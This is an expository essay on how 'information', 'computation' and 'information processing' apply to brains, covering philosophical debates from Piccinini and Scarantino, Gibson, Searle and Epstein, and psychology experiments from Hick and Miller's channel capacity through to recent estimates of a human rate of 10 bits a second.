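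People came to conflate these claims for historical reasons. The concept of computation came from mathematical logic. In the 1930s Turing and other logicians defined exactly what it means to get a result by following a step-by-step procedure, and in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used Turing's idea to describe the activity of brain cells. The concept of information came from engineering, through Shannon's work on communication and Norbert Wiener's on automatic control. Early cybernetics kept the two concepts distinct. Signals brought information into an organism or machine, which used computation on that information to control its behavior. As the vocabulary spread through psychology and neuroscience, many people stopped distinguishing the two.

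### One sentence, three kinds of information

Piccinini and Scarantino illustrate the senses of "information" with the sentence "I have a toothache". It carries Shannon information if some process generates its letters with definite probabilities.

The sentence carries natural information about toothache if people's use of it is reliably connected to having one. In 2010, Piccinini and Scarantino followed theories that treat this connection as a law of nature. Those theories rule out false natural information, as Dretske's demand for certainty did. In a later chapter, they also allow for probabilistic theories such as Scarantino's. On those theories, a child who invents a toothache to stay home from school still gives natural information about toothache if most people who complain of one are in pain.

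Finally, the sentence has semantic content because of what its words mean in English, and this content is false when the child says it. Piccinini and Scarantino call semantic content "non-natural information", after a distinction by the philosopher Paul Grice. In Grice's example, three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, and they still mean this if the conductor rings by mistake.

Computation requires none of the three. In digital computation, a system transforms strings of digits by a general rule. A digit is any state that the system can reliably distinguish from its other states, and it need not stand for anything. Piccinini and Scarantino define a much broader "generic" computation, which covers any process whose function is to transform states by a rule that depends only on the differences between them, and not on what they are made of. The brain's processing of spikes, the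 brief electrical pulses that neurons emit, seems to qualify because it depends mainly on their rate. Piccinini and Scarantino admit that this makes "the brain computes" a trivial claim. Whether brains perform *digital* computation is a harder question, and Piccinini thinks that they probably don't.

### A repeater, a thermostat, a tree and a sorting program

The distinctions are easier to see in simple cases than in brains.

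| | Shannon information | Natural information | Semantic content | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone repeater | Passes it on | Passes it on | Makes no use of it | Generic only |
| Thermostat | Up to one bit per reading | Uses it | Only if its design supplies a standard of error | Generic; digital in electronic models |
| Tree rings | Carry it | Carry it | None | None |
| Sorting meaningless strings | Depends on how predictable the strings are | None about the outside world | None | Digital |

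Repeaters along a telephone line amplify the fading signal. By the data processing inequality, a repeater's output can't carry more information about the caller's voice than its input did. The current is also reliably correlated with the sound at the mouthpiece, so the repeater handles natural information. The caller's words have semantic content, but the repeater amplifies a marriage proposal, a lie and a burst of static in the same way. Piccinini and Scarantino count any processing of Shannon information or natural information as generic computation, so a simple amplifier belongs in that column of the table.

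In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch that starts the furnace. If the room is too cold half the time and the strip never fails, the position of the switch provides one bit of information about whether the room is too cold. The thermostat uses this connection, which explains why the furnace runs when people need it. If someone holds a candle under the strip in a freezing room, the furnace stays off. Whether the strip has then *misrepresented* the temperature depends on whether a designer's purpose can give it content, as natural selection does for alarm calls on functional theories. An electronic thermostat uses the same natural information to keep the room warm, but it converts the temperature into digits and compares them with the setting, while the strip uses no digits.

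Something can carry information without processing it. Suppose the trees in a forest are from 1 to 128 years old, with each age equally common. The number of rings in a tree then carries 7 bits about its age, but nothing in the tree responds to that number. A forester who counts the rings processes the information, and one who misses a ring forms a false belief, though the rings themselves were not false. Piccinini and Scarantino deliberately set no limits on what counts as processing, but it must at least involve something happening to the states that carry the information, or because of them.

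The computer is the reverse case. A program that sorts ten different strings such as "2#r %h@", character by character, is doing ordinary computation, even though the strings mean nothing and have no connection with anything outside the machine. If everyone knows in advance which strings will arrive and in what order, the entropy of the input is zero, but the computer still sorts them. If the ten strings arrive in random order, that order has an entropy of log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits, and the sorted list retains none of it. A computer that regulates a car's fuel injection also applies rules to digits, but its digits are connected to the state of the engine. Its output suits the engine because of that connection, not because the machine is computing.

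### The charge of equivocation

An argument equivocates when it relies on two meanings of a word as if they were one. Critics of information-processing psychology suspect it of doing this with "information", and one can set out their case as follows:

1. Cognition depends on content: what people do depends on what they perceive, believe and want.
2. Shannon's measure is not a measure of content.
3. Information-processing theories get their rigor from Shannon.
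4. Therefore, that rigor does not extend to what these theories claim about cognition.

Suppose a psychologist asks a volunteer to press one of four buttons to show which of four equally likely lights has come on. The volunteer never makes a mistake, so the presses convey 2 bits about the lights. This measurement doesn't establish what the volunteer knows or believes about which light came on. Like the garrison with the wrong codebook, a second volunteer who reads the panel from right to left gets every answer wrong, yet those presses also convey 2 bits, because each light still leads to a different button.

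Some philosophers reject the first premise. According to Piccinini and Scarantino, Stephen Stich and William Ramsey defend theories on which cognition involves computation but not representation. The sorting program shows that computation doesn't require representations, contrary to other philosophers who have called this position incoherent on the grounds that it does. The drawback of the position is that a theory of vision could describe how brain states cause one another, but could not explain any of them as a mistake about what is in front of the eyes.

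Hardly anyone disputes the second premise if it concerns the number of bits. Even Isaac, who finds a kind of content in Shannon's theory, doesn't find it in that number.

Piccinini and Scarantino's work casts most doubt on the third premise. That premise fits the early days, when the psychologist George Miller made Shannon's concept the foundation of a new science of mind. But Piccinini and Scarantino think that neuroscientists who speak of information processing now generally mean natural information in neural responses, and that the computational theory of mind took its mathematics from Turing. A theory of how children subtract can specify an exact procedure and predict which wrong answers they will give without mentioning bits. The argument therefore succeeds against anyone who offers a number of bits as evidence of what somebody believes, but not against a theory that has an independent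 account of content and tests it separately.

### Information outside the head

In *"Information" in Visual Theory*, an unpublished manuscript, the psychologist James Gibson (1969) distinguishes two "radically different" meanings of "information". Most theories of vision assumed that the information consists of impulses in the optic nerve, which the brain has to interpret. Gibson thought the information was in the light itself. Light arrives from every direction at any place where an observer could stand, and the surrounding surfaces give it a structure. This information has no sender, receiver or code, and it is outside the observer, who only has to attend to it.

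Gibson's observer also moves. What the eyes register changes each time they shift, and this exploration is part of seeing. He complained that laboratories studied vision with impoverished inputs and then credited the brain with supplying what was missing. In a passage that leads into *The Theory of Affordances*, he uses the term "visual kinesthesis" for picking up the flow of light past a moving observer, which provides information about the observer's own movement.

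A changing pattern of light can show how soon an approaching car will arrive, which a snapshot can't. A car 1.8 meters wide and 40 meters away takes up an angle of about 0.045 radians. If it approaches at 20 meters a second, the angle grows at 0.0225 radians a second. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives 2 seconds, the time until the car arrives if its speed stays constant. A toy car one tenth as wide, 4 meters away and moving at 2 meters a second, would produce the same angle and rate of growth, and would also arrive in 2 seconds. An animal can't tell from the light which car is coming, but by responding to the ratio it can get out of the way in time without estimating size, distance or speed.

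The same idea appears in the psychologist Robert Epstein's *The empty brain*, a well-known 2016 attack on information processing. Epstein contrasts two explanations of how a baseball player catches a fly ball. In the first, the player estimates the force and angle of the hit, builds an internal model of the ball's path and runs according to the model. In the second, which Michael McBeath and colleagues published in 1995, the player keeps moving so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line relative to home plate and the background. Epstein calls this method completely free of computations, representations and algorithms.

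The two explanations make different predictions. If the floodlights went out while the ball was in the air, a player with an internal model could keep running toward the predicted spot, but a player steering by the ball's apparent path would have nothing to steer by. A result in favor of steering would count against an internal model. It would not rule out information processing in the player's brain, because the player has to change speed or direction whenever the path begins to curve, and something in the player must respond to that curve, as something in a thermostat responds to the cold.

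Gibson's information is natural information in the light. He had good reason to deny that seeing is like receiving a telegram, and perhaps also that the brain has to interpret what it receives. But some cells must do the work of "attending" to the ratio of an angle to its rate of growth, and a biologist will want to know which cells do it and how. Piccinini and Scarantino therefore hold that Gibsonian psychology may or may not conflict with information-processing psychology, depending on what "information processing" means.

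### In the eye of the beholder

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle (1990) raises a different objection, that nobody could ever *discover* computation or information processing in a brain. A computer has no zeros and ones inside it. Its circuits may be at 4 volts and 7 volts, and engineers have agreed to treat one voltage as a 1 and the other as a 0. They could have used cogs or water pipes instead. Searle concludes that symbols, unlike physical features such as mass, exist only relative to someone who treats physical states as symbols. Similarly, a rock can have the shape of a chair but functions as a chair only for someone who sits on it.

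On a loose enough definition of computation, anything computes anything. Searle remarks that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. He grants that a stricter definition, one that requires the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall. Pressing a key changes what a real word processor does next, and nothing comparable is true of the wall. But he thinks the deeper problem is that the brain, if it is a computer, needs a user to interpret its states, as a computer from a shop does. Theories that describe the visual system as producing a "description" of the scene raise the question of who reads it. Answering that a smaller agent inside the brain reads it, and that this agent is made up of still simpler ones, only moves the problem, because even the simplest agent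 must treat something as a 0 or a 1.

Searle applies this to information processing with the example of an oncoming car. A computational model of vision takes in data about the light on the retina and prints "There is a car coming toward me". In a person, light sets off electrochemical reactions that end in a visual experience, an event as concrete as digestion. Scientists can model digestion or a hurricane as information processing, but nobody infers that stomachs and hurricanes are information processors, and Searle thinks the inference is no more justified for brains.

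Tree rings are the best reply to Searle. In *Consciousness and Language*, a review of his collected essays, the philosopher Joëlle Proust points out that he accepts a "perfectly reasonable, but different" sense in which the rings contain information about a tree's age, because the two vary together exactly. This needs no reader, since trees had rings before there were people to count them. Drawing on Dretske, Proust adds that for such information to play a part in behavior, a brain state must vary with something outside, regularly trigger a response, and have the function of carrying that information. None of this depends on an observer's interpretation if functions come from evolution or learning.

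Searle is partly right about Shannon's measure, because an observer has to choose the possibilities and probabilities used to calculate bits. But once those are chosen, whether a cell fires more often when cars approach doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A letter to The New York Review of Books replying to one of his reviews compares information to food. Whether a substance is food depends on both the animal and the substance, but sand is never food. A relation between two things can be a fact without being a feature of either one alone.

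Searle also quotes a classic 1959 study of the frog's visual system and observes that its explanation is entirely anatomical and physiological, with no mention of a program. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks that biology is only the hardware and that the real explanation lies elsewhere. But the passage he quotes describes a nerve fiber that fires when a sharp edge, whatever its shape, moves into the fiber's field and stops there. The passage therefore describes what the firing is connected to, and that connection is natural information whether or not anyone uses the word.

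A 2013 exchange in The New York Review of Books shows that Searle's main concern is consciousness. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi agreed with him that Shannon's information is relative to an observer, but said that their theory of consciousness used another kind, "integrated information", which belongs to a system from its own point of view. Searle replied that this kind was observer-relative too, and that even if it weren't, they would still need to explain why a system that has it should feel anything. His arguments are strong against inferring a conscious mind from information processing, but they don't show that brains lack natural information or make no use of it.

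### Metaphor, idealization and literal truth

Epstein mainly argues that information processing is a metaphor mistaken for a fact. People earlier explained the mind in terms of clay and spirit, the flow of fluids, springs and gears, and the telegraph, and he expects the computer metaphor to be replaced too. He thinks the current view depends on a bad syllogism, which says that because all computers can behave intelligently and all computers are information processors, everything that can behave intelligently is an information processor. That conclusion doesn't follow, but defenders such as Piccinini and Scarantino don't argue this way. They start from the observed connections between neural events and the environment, which would exist even if nobody had ever built a computer.

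In Epstein's best-known illustration, a classroom exercise, a student draws a dollar bill from memory and then draws another while looking at one. The first drawing is far worse, although she has seen dollar bills thousands of times. Epstein infers that her brain contains no stored picture of a bill and has simply "changed in an orderly way" that lets her see the bill again, to some extent, in her mind. The exercise is good evidence against an exact copy. But Epstein also remarks that if she had never seen a dollar bill, her first drawing would probably not have resembled the second at all. Seeing bills therefore left a lasting change in her that makes her drawing resemble them. That change counts as storage in the sense of natural information, even if the copy is poor, and rate-distortion theory covers poor copies as well as perfect ones.

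Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) reports a reply by David Krakauer, a complex systems researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks Epstein confuses the technical and everyday meanings of "information" and "computation". Scientists can measure information in the technical sense, and Krakauer cites cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve electrically, as proof that the measurements are useful. The implants are a good answer to the charge that information processing is only a metaphor, since their designers must decide which differences between sounds to preserve. But to find out whether a patient has understood a sentence, the designers have to ask the patient. Krakauer's examples support the claim that the brain processes Shannon information and natural information, but they do not settle whether it processes semantic content.

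Part of the dispute is over the word "computer". Computer scientists generally use it for any physical system that could in theory carry out any algorithm, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can do that, so human brains are literally computers by this definition. Outside computer science, the word means a manufactured device that takes in data, works through a program step by step and puts out a result. Brains do many things at once and continually steer a body whose movements change what the senses receive next, so they are not computers in this sense and don't much resemble them. Epstein, who compares brains with desktop computers, can be right under the second definition while his opponents are right under the first.

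Agreeing on a definition would end that part of the dispute, but it wouldn't explain vision. The person with the pencil shows that people can follow any program. This doesn't show that they see by following one, just as being able to do long division doesn't show that they walk by doing it.

In *The Idealized Mind*, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff (2025) is more careful about metaphors than Epstein but reaches a similar conclusion. Physicists explain real gases with the ideal gas, in which molecules have no size, although no such gas exists. Kirchhoff holds that all models of the mind as computing, representing or processing information are idealized in the same way. He thinks they may be useful but are false if taken literally, because the brain does not compute or process information and neurons do not send messages. In *The brain, in theory*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette also rejects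 these concepts, because they come from engineering and nobody engineered the brain.

Maley, in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, objects that Kirchhoff's reasoning would apply to every physical system. If brains don't compute because they only approximate a mathematical description, laptops don't compute either. Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, denies going that far but holds that no physical system carries out the exact mathematics. His example is the Laplacian of a Gaussian, a formula that picks out places in an image where the brightness changes sharply. It uses a bell curve that extends forever without reaching zero, and no machine can apply an infinite curve. However, the curve falls to less than a ten-millionth of its full height by six standard deviations from its center, so a program that ignores the rest makes an error far too small to see. Egan, in *Some Physical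 Systems (Literally) Compute*, defends the ordinary view in her title. A calculator that gives 0.3333333 for one third has computed the answer to seven places, and it seems perverse to deny that it has because the decimals should go on forever.

Idealization also undermines claims about information less than claims about exact computation. Real gases have pressure even though no gas is ideal. Similarly, a scientist who estimates the mutual information between lights and nerve impulses makes simplifying assumptions about probabilities, which may make the estimate somewhat wrong, but the scientist does not assume that the lights and impulses are connected. Drayson makes the related point in *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories* that a theory can be true even if most of its models misrepresent their subject.

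Kirchhoff's comparison has a different weakness when applied to representation. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Kirchhoff's introduction to the book, observes that physicists know what friction is before they imagine a plane without it. But scientists use "representation" for a correlation, a meaning, a role in the brain's workings or an experience, and until they choose one, it is unclear what the models idealize.

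### What the definitions leave open

"The brain processes information about the approaching car" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. A claim about Shannon information needs a set of traffic situations, their probabilities and recordings of the brain's responses, from which a researcher can calculate a number of bits. For natural information, the connection between the brain's response and the car must hold on the streets where the person walks. For processing, that connection must affect something that happens next. To show that the brain computes in the generic sense, a researcher must find a rule that relates states such as spike rates and would work equally well in another material. Digital computation also requires distinct digits.

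Piccinini and Scarantino (2010), in *Information Processing, Computation and Cognition*, defend all three senses of information processing as relevant to the study of the mind. Their case is strongest for natural information, because neuroscientists often find neural activity that varies with events in the environment. Shannon's formulas can measure some aspects of any such connection. Their case for semantic content rests mainly on words and concepts, where it is hard to reject because people say and think false things every day. It does not automatically extend to the cells of the visual system, which have no conventions to give their firing a meaning. Suppose a pedestrian jumps back from a shadow and shouts "Car!" Everyone in this dispute would agree that the shout was mistaken. They disagree about whether anything in the pedestrian's visual system was already mistaken before the shout,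 and defining "information" or "computer" will not settle that disagreement.

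## Bits in experimental psychology

Within a few years of Shannon's 1948 paper, psychologists were using his measures to study people. Laboratory experiments suited the mathematics better than the initiation rituals Bateson studied, because an experimenter decides which stimuli to present and how often. Psychologists treated a volunteer responding to the stimuli as a communication channel, and hoped to measure the person's capacity as engineers measured a telegraph line's.

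### Lamps and targets

In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick measured how long people take to choose. Volunteers faced a set of two to ten lamps, which lit in random order, and pressed the matching key as soon as one came on. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each additional lamp added less time than the one before. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment the next year with the choices expressed in bits, and reaction time rose nearly in a straight line with the number of bits. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a survey of such measurements, puts the rate at about 5 bits a second. At that rate, going from four lamps to eight, an increase of one bit, adds about a fifth of a second.

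Hyman also lit some lamps more often than others. People reacted faster when the lamps were easier to predict, so their average reaction times followed the entropy rather than Hartley's count. The straight line doesn't establish that they were repeatedly halving the possibilities, like the guesser in the card game. Someone who waits until the evidence for one lamp clearly outweighs the evidence for all the others would also take longer when there are more lamps.

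Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, applied the same unit to movement in 1954. In one of his tasks, volunteers tapped a stylus back and forth between two metal plates as fast as they could. Fitts rated the difficulty of a movement as

log₂(2*A*/*W*) bits,

where *A* is the distance between the centers of the plates and *W* is their width. Plates one inch wide and eight inches apart give log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Doubling the distance adds a bit, and so does halving the width. The time per movement is roughly a constant plus *b* times the number of bits, and *Interactive Inference* (2025) describes *b* as the average time per bit of difficulty. Designers of computer interfaces still use the rule to predict how long people will take to reach a button on a screen. In all four of Fitts's tasks, well-practiced volunteers reached 10 to 12 bits a second at their best, according to Zheng and Meister, so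 a four-bit movement takes them a little under 0.4 seconds.

Fitts modeled his formula on Shannon's treatment of noisy continuous signals, with the distance as the signal and the permitted error as the noise. His bits describe how precisely the hand has to land, whereas Hick's measure uncertainty about which lamp will light. A person tapping back and forth between two plates always goes to the other plate next, so the entropy of the next target is zero. The four bits describe the required precision as if the hand were selecting one inch-wide slot from a row of sixteen.

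### How many tones can a listener name?

The best-known paper of the period, Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), brings together experiments on absolute judgment, in which people identify a single stimulus with nothing to compare it to. Irwin Pollack, for example, played tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles a second and asked listeners to identify each one by number. He told them the right answer after every response. Listeners made no mistakes with two or three tones and few with four, but mistakes were frequent with five or more, and there were many with fourteen.

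Fourteen equally likely tones carry 3.8 bits each. As Pollack increased the number of tones, the mutual information between tones and answers rose to about 2 bits and then leveled off at about 2.5, however many tones he added. That is equivalent to naming six tones without error. Miller called this limit the listener's channel capacity, and found similar limits for other senses:

| What people judged | Bits per judgment | Equivalent number of categories |
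|---|---|---|
| Curvature of a line (the lowest result) | 1.6 | 3 |
| Saltiness of water | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Position of a pointer on a scale | 3.25 | 10 |
| Pitch and loudness together | 3.1 | 9 |
| Position of a dot in a square | 4.6 | 24 |
| Six properties of a tone together | 7.2 | 150 |

For stimuli that varied in one respect, the average was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories. Measuring in bits made it possible to compare stimuli as different as the strength of a salt solution and the position of a pointer, which have no other obvious common measure.

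The last rows of the table suggest that people can recognize hundreds of faces and thousands of words because these differ in many properties at once. Each additional property raises the total number of bits transmitted, though by less than people transmit when judging that property alone. Judging pitch and loudness together gives 3.1 bits, while the separate figures add up to 4.8. Extra properties help even if they supply no new information. When squares varied in size, brightness and hue in perfect step, people transmitted 4.1 bits, compared with an average of about 2.7 for one property at a time. This redundancy helps in the same way as sending each digit twice over the armies' noisy line.

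The cause of the limit is less clear. When Pollack changed the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20, the number of bits hardly changed. If the ear were just blurring neighboring tones, crowding them into a narrower range should have caused many more confusions. Listeners who could tell five high tones apart, and also five low ones, could not name all ten when Pollack mixed them. Some musicians with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 tones, which Miller admitted he couldn't explain. These results suggest that the limit comes more from trouble remembering which name goes with which tone than from hearing. *Paradigm versus praxis* also concludes that such experiments do not reveal sensory processes.

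### Bits and chunks

Most people can repeat back about seven digits after hearing them once, and they can name about seven categories of tone. Miller at first assumed that both limits had the same cause. If memory holds a fixed amount of information, the number of items it can hold should depend on how many bits each carries. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so people should remember only two or three.

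John Hayes tested this prediction by reading lists aloud at one item a second. Each list consisted of binary digits, decimal digits, letters, letters mixed with digits, or one-syllable words drawn from a set of 1,000. People remembered about nine binary digits and about five words. Nine binary digits carry 9 bits and five words carry about 50, so the information remembered rose more than fivefold while the number of items fell by less than half. Pollack repeated the experiment more elaborately and found that the information people retained rose almost in proportion to the information per item.

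Miller concluded that absolute judgment is limited by the number of bits and immediate memory by the number of *chunks*, his word for the familiar units into which a person groups input. In his example, someone learning Morse code at first hears each dot and dash as a separate chunk. Later the letters become chunks, then the words, and the learner can remember a much longer stretch of the message.

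Sidney Smith showed how large the effect can be. He taught volunteers to regroup binary digits and give each group a new name. With groups of three, the eighteen digits

101 000 100 111 001 110

become 5 0 4 7 1 6. After five or ten minutes of study, every volunteer could remember more binary digits than before, though fewer than Smith had expected, apparently because translating one group distracted them from the next. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic. He could remember 12 digits in the base-eight system that groups of three produce. Grouping in pairs allowed him to repeat 24 binary digits, grouping in threes 36, and grouping in fours or fives about 40.

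Smith's method is a code in the strict sense, since anyone who knows it can recover the original digits. The eighteen random digits therefore carry 18 bits before and after recoding, and a calculation from the probabilities of the lists would not show the change that quadrupled his span. To predict how much a person will remember, a psychologist needs to know which groups that person has learned to treat as units.

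The chunk theory can easily become circular if one counts as a chunk whatever makes the total come to seven. Miller acknowledged that the definition was loose. Hayes's volunteers remembered five words, but each word had about three speech sounds, so one could equally say that they remembered fifteen sounds. Smith's experiment avoids this circularity because he fixed the grouping before measuring the span. His own results matched the prediction for groups of two and three, and fell somewhat short for larger groups.

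Learned grouping also matters outside the laboratory. Miller thought that people constantly recode what they see into words and later remember the words. An eyewitness who described a car to himself as "speeding" may later recall details that fit the description, whether or not he saw them. The errors follow from his particular choice of words, which Miller thought depended on his whole life history. Bits can measure how accurate the testimony is over a set of possible events, but they don't explain why the errors fit the witness's description.

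### Luce's explanation of the decline

Enthusiasm faded within a couple of decades. In *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?* (*Review of General Psychology*, 2003), the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce argued that the main reason was that Shannon's theory treats the members of a message set as interchangeable. They have probabilities but no order or degrees of similarity. An engineer can ignore such relations, but the stimuli in a psychology experiment have structure, and people respond to it.

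Suppose two listeners try to identify eight equally likely tones, numbered from lowest to highest. The first can always narrow a tone down to a neighboring pair (1 or 2, 3 or 4, and so on) but has to guess which of the two it is. The second has to guess between 1 and 5, 2 and 6, and so on. The first listener's mistakes suggest that similar tones sound alike, as expected, while the second's would surprise hearing researchers. Both listeners still transmit exactly 2 of the available 3 bits.

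Reaction times also depend on how signals are matched to responses. In 1959 J. A. Leonard asked volunteers to rest their fingers on a set of keys, and signaled which one to press by making it vibrate. They reacted about as fast with eight possible keys as with two, even though the choice had risen from 1 bit to 3. Hick's fifth of a second per bit is therefore not a constant for all human choices. His volunteers had to learn which key went with which lamp, while Leonard's felt the signal under the finger they had to press with.

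Psychologists also found it hard to measure how uncertain people feel and to connect uncertainty with how good or bad the possible outcomes are, according to Luce, whom Nelson cites in *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*. A patient waiting for a biopsy result and a spectator waiting for a coin to land may both face one bit of uncertainty, but a theory of their behavior has to distinguish them.

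Donald Laming, a psychologist who had studied reaction times since the 1960s, criticized psychologists' choice of mathematics. *Statistical Information, Uncertainty, and Bayes' Theorem* (2001) groups some of their applications under the heading "Mathematical theories that are not matched to the psychological task". His longer critique, *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* (2010), treats uncertainty as a potential in the physicist's sense, like the height of a weight above the floor, and information as what a fall in that potential yields. There are several measures of information, and the right one depends on the question.

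The comparison with a channel fails in one respect, because Shannon's capacity theorem applies only to senders who can encode a long run of messages together. Hick's volunteers had to respond to each lamp before the next one lit, so they had no run to encode, and Pollack's listeners also answered one tone at a time. The figure of 2.5 bits still correctly measures how closely the listeners' answers followed the tones. But calling it a capacity implies that a suitable code would let them send 2.5 bits per tone almost without error, and none of these experiments tested that.

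### A distance function for color words

In 2018, Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby answered Luce's objection in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* by using the part of Shannon's work in which a distance function measures how bad each mistake is. Languages divide up colors differently. Some use one word for both green and blue, and some have only three or four basic color words. The researchers asked whether these vocabularies are good compromises between using few distinctions and being understood.

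In their model, a speaker has a color in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to reconstruct the color. Both represent the color as a probability distribution over similar colors, and the listener's distribution, which is based on the word, is usually wider. The distortion is the difference between the two distributions, measured as the extra bits needed to encode colors drawn from the speaker's distribution with a code designed for the listener's. The rate is the mutual information between the speaker's color and the word.

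A language with one color word has a rate of zero, and its listeners learn nothing. A language with a separate word for each of the 330 color chips used in the fieldwork would have a rate of 8.4 bits if people needed every chip equally often. For every rate in between, the mathematics gives the lowest distortion any vocabulary could achieve. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared these ideal vocabularies with English and 110 languages from the World Color Survey, whose speakers had named the chips one by one. All the languages came close to the limit. They also came closer than artificial versions the researchers made by shifting each language's categories around the color circle. As the permitted rate rose, the ideal vocabulary split its categories in roughly the order linguists had proposed for the growth of real vocabularies.

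If someone reassigned the chips to words at random but kept each category the same size, the mutual information between chips and words (the rate) would stay the same, again assuming that every chip is equally common. The distortion would increase, because "red" would now cover unrelated colors and listeners would do much worse. Luce's objection therefore holds for the measures that psychologists borrowed in the 1950s, but not for Shannon's theory as a whole.

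The distances in the model come from a standard map of color space, built from people's judgments of how different two colors look. The model also needs an estimate of how often people want to talk about each color. Meaning enters the model through the distance function, which makes it a small error to hear "red" and imagine a slightly different red, but a large one to imagine green. Psychologists have studied color differences for more than a century, but nobody has a comparable map for "justice" or "Tuesday", so extending the method to most of the vocabulary would first require finding one. Zaslavsky returned to Luce's question in a 2024 talk at the University of California, Irvine, *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?*, whose subtitle refers to "grounded meaning representations".

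### Ten bits a second

The idea of a single human capacity has recently come back. Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at Caltech whose survey appeared in the journal *Neuron* in January 2025, argue that human behavior of every kind runs at about 10 bits a second. Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries about one bit for a reader who knows the preceding text:

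2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits a second.

Meister told The Transmitter that in the next second the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters, or about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

The other figures come from similar calculations. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a champion who solves it blindfolded studies it for 5.5 seconds beforehand, which works out to 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits a second. Another, who memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, took in 4.9. Reading, at 28 to 45 bits a second, and recognizing objects, at 30 to 50, are at the top of the range. "About 10" is a rough center for figures that differ by as much as tenfold, although the tasks have very little in common.

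Calculating any of these figures requires first choosing a set of possible messages, and here the task determines that set. Two keystrokes count as different actions if they produce different letters. Striking a key harder or holding it down a millisecond longer counts as noise, and so does blinking. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about the task's outcome a person eliminates per second. Zheng and Meister openly state that they rely on a task to make this choice. They point out that without one, the entropy of behavior would depend on whether an observer measured the scratching of a toe in microns or in centimeters.

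The figure also depends on how well the observer can predict what comes next. An observer who knew only how often each letter occurs in English would need about 4 bits per character, and would put the same typist's rate at 40 bits a second. Estimates for speech differ for the same reason. An analysis of 17 languages gives 39 bits a second, but Zheng and Meister note that this figure still includes much of the redundancy. Using one bit per character, they calculate 13 bits a second for listening to English.

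Zheng and Meister compare the 10 bits a second with the information that reaches the senses. One cone cell, a light detector in the retina, can transmit about 270 bits a second. An eye has 6 million cones, which together can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, each of which can fire some 50 times a second at about 2 bits per spike, so it carries at most 100 million bits a second. Zheng and Meister round the input to a billion bits a second and divide by 10. The resulting ratio, 100 million, may in their view be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

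But the two sides of this ratio use different message sets. The billion-bit figure includes every change in light that the cones could register, whether or not it matters to the typist, while the ten-bit figure includes only differences between letters. If the eye's input were also measured by differences between letters, the grain of the paper and the shade of the ink would not count, and the manuscript would supply about 10 bits a second to someone reading at typing speed. Applying the eye's standard to the typist would mean counting every measurable movement of the body. The billion is also a capacity, and ordinary scenes convey less because neighboring cones usually receive similar light.

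Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, has estimated the information rate of the body's movements. It counts 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, sampled ten times a second, which gives 14 × 3.32 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second. The calculation assumes that every joint moves independently of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. Real joints don't, so the true figure for these 14 groups at this level of detail must be lower. But the body has more than 200 ways to move, many of them under much finer control than ten positions.

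Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects to leaving out such control. He told The New York Times (2024) that the case for conscious tasks was "airtight", but that the survey had omitted standing, walking and recovering from a trip. Including them could make the rate much higher. Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued in print in 2025 that the brain works at more than 10 bits a second. When a person catches a foot on a curb, the task is clearly to avoid falling, and many small differences in how the legs respond affect whether the person succeeds, so those differences count as signal under Zheng and Meister's own rule.

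An experimenter could measure how many bits this adds by pushing people in unpredictable directions as they walk and calculating the mutual information between the pushes and the corrections. Zheng and Meister did a similar calculation for a tethered fly, using published measurements of how it tried to turn when its surroundings rotated. They found a rate of 0.62 bits a second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in the fly's visual system conveys about such motion. They concede that the rate may be higher for a fly in free flight, which steers in more than one dimension.

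Part of their puzzle remains despite these objections. Even if a person's output came to 465 bits a second, the senses would still take in about 2 million times as much. More importantly, people follow only one conversation at a party, and chess grandmasters consider one line of play at a time, although the brain seems to have enough cells to do more in parallel. But producing a few bits of output can still take a lot of work. Zheng and Meister themselves mention AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, which used 650,000 artificial neurons to reduce a picture of 1.2 million bits to one of 1,000 categories, a choice that takes only 10 bits to specify.

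The figure of 10 bits a second is already used in arguments about other subjects. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, borrows an estimate that a person storing information at that rate, day and night for 100 years, would remember under 4 gigabytes. The brain's synapses could in principle store about 50,000 gigabytes, and Cook infers that different memories must be massively interleaved. But the 4-gigabyte estimate rests on tests in which people reproduced what they had studied. Those tests don't measure learning that people can't recite, such as how to ride a bicycle, which also changes the brain.

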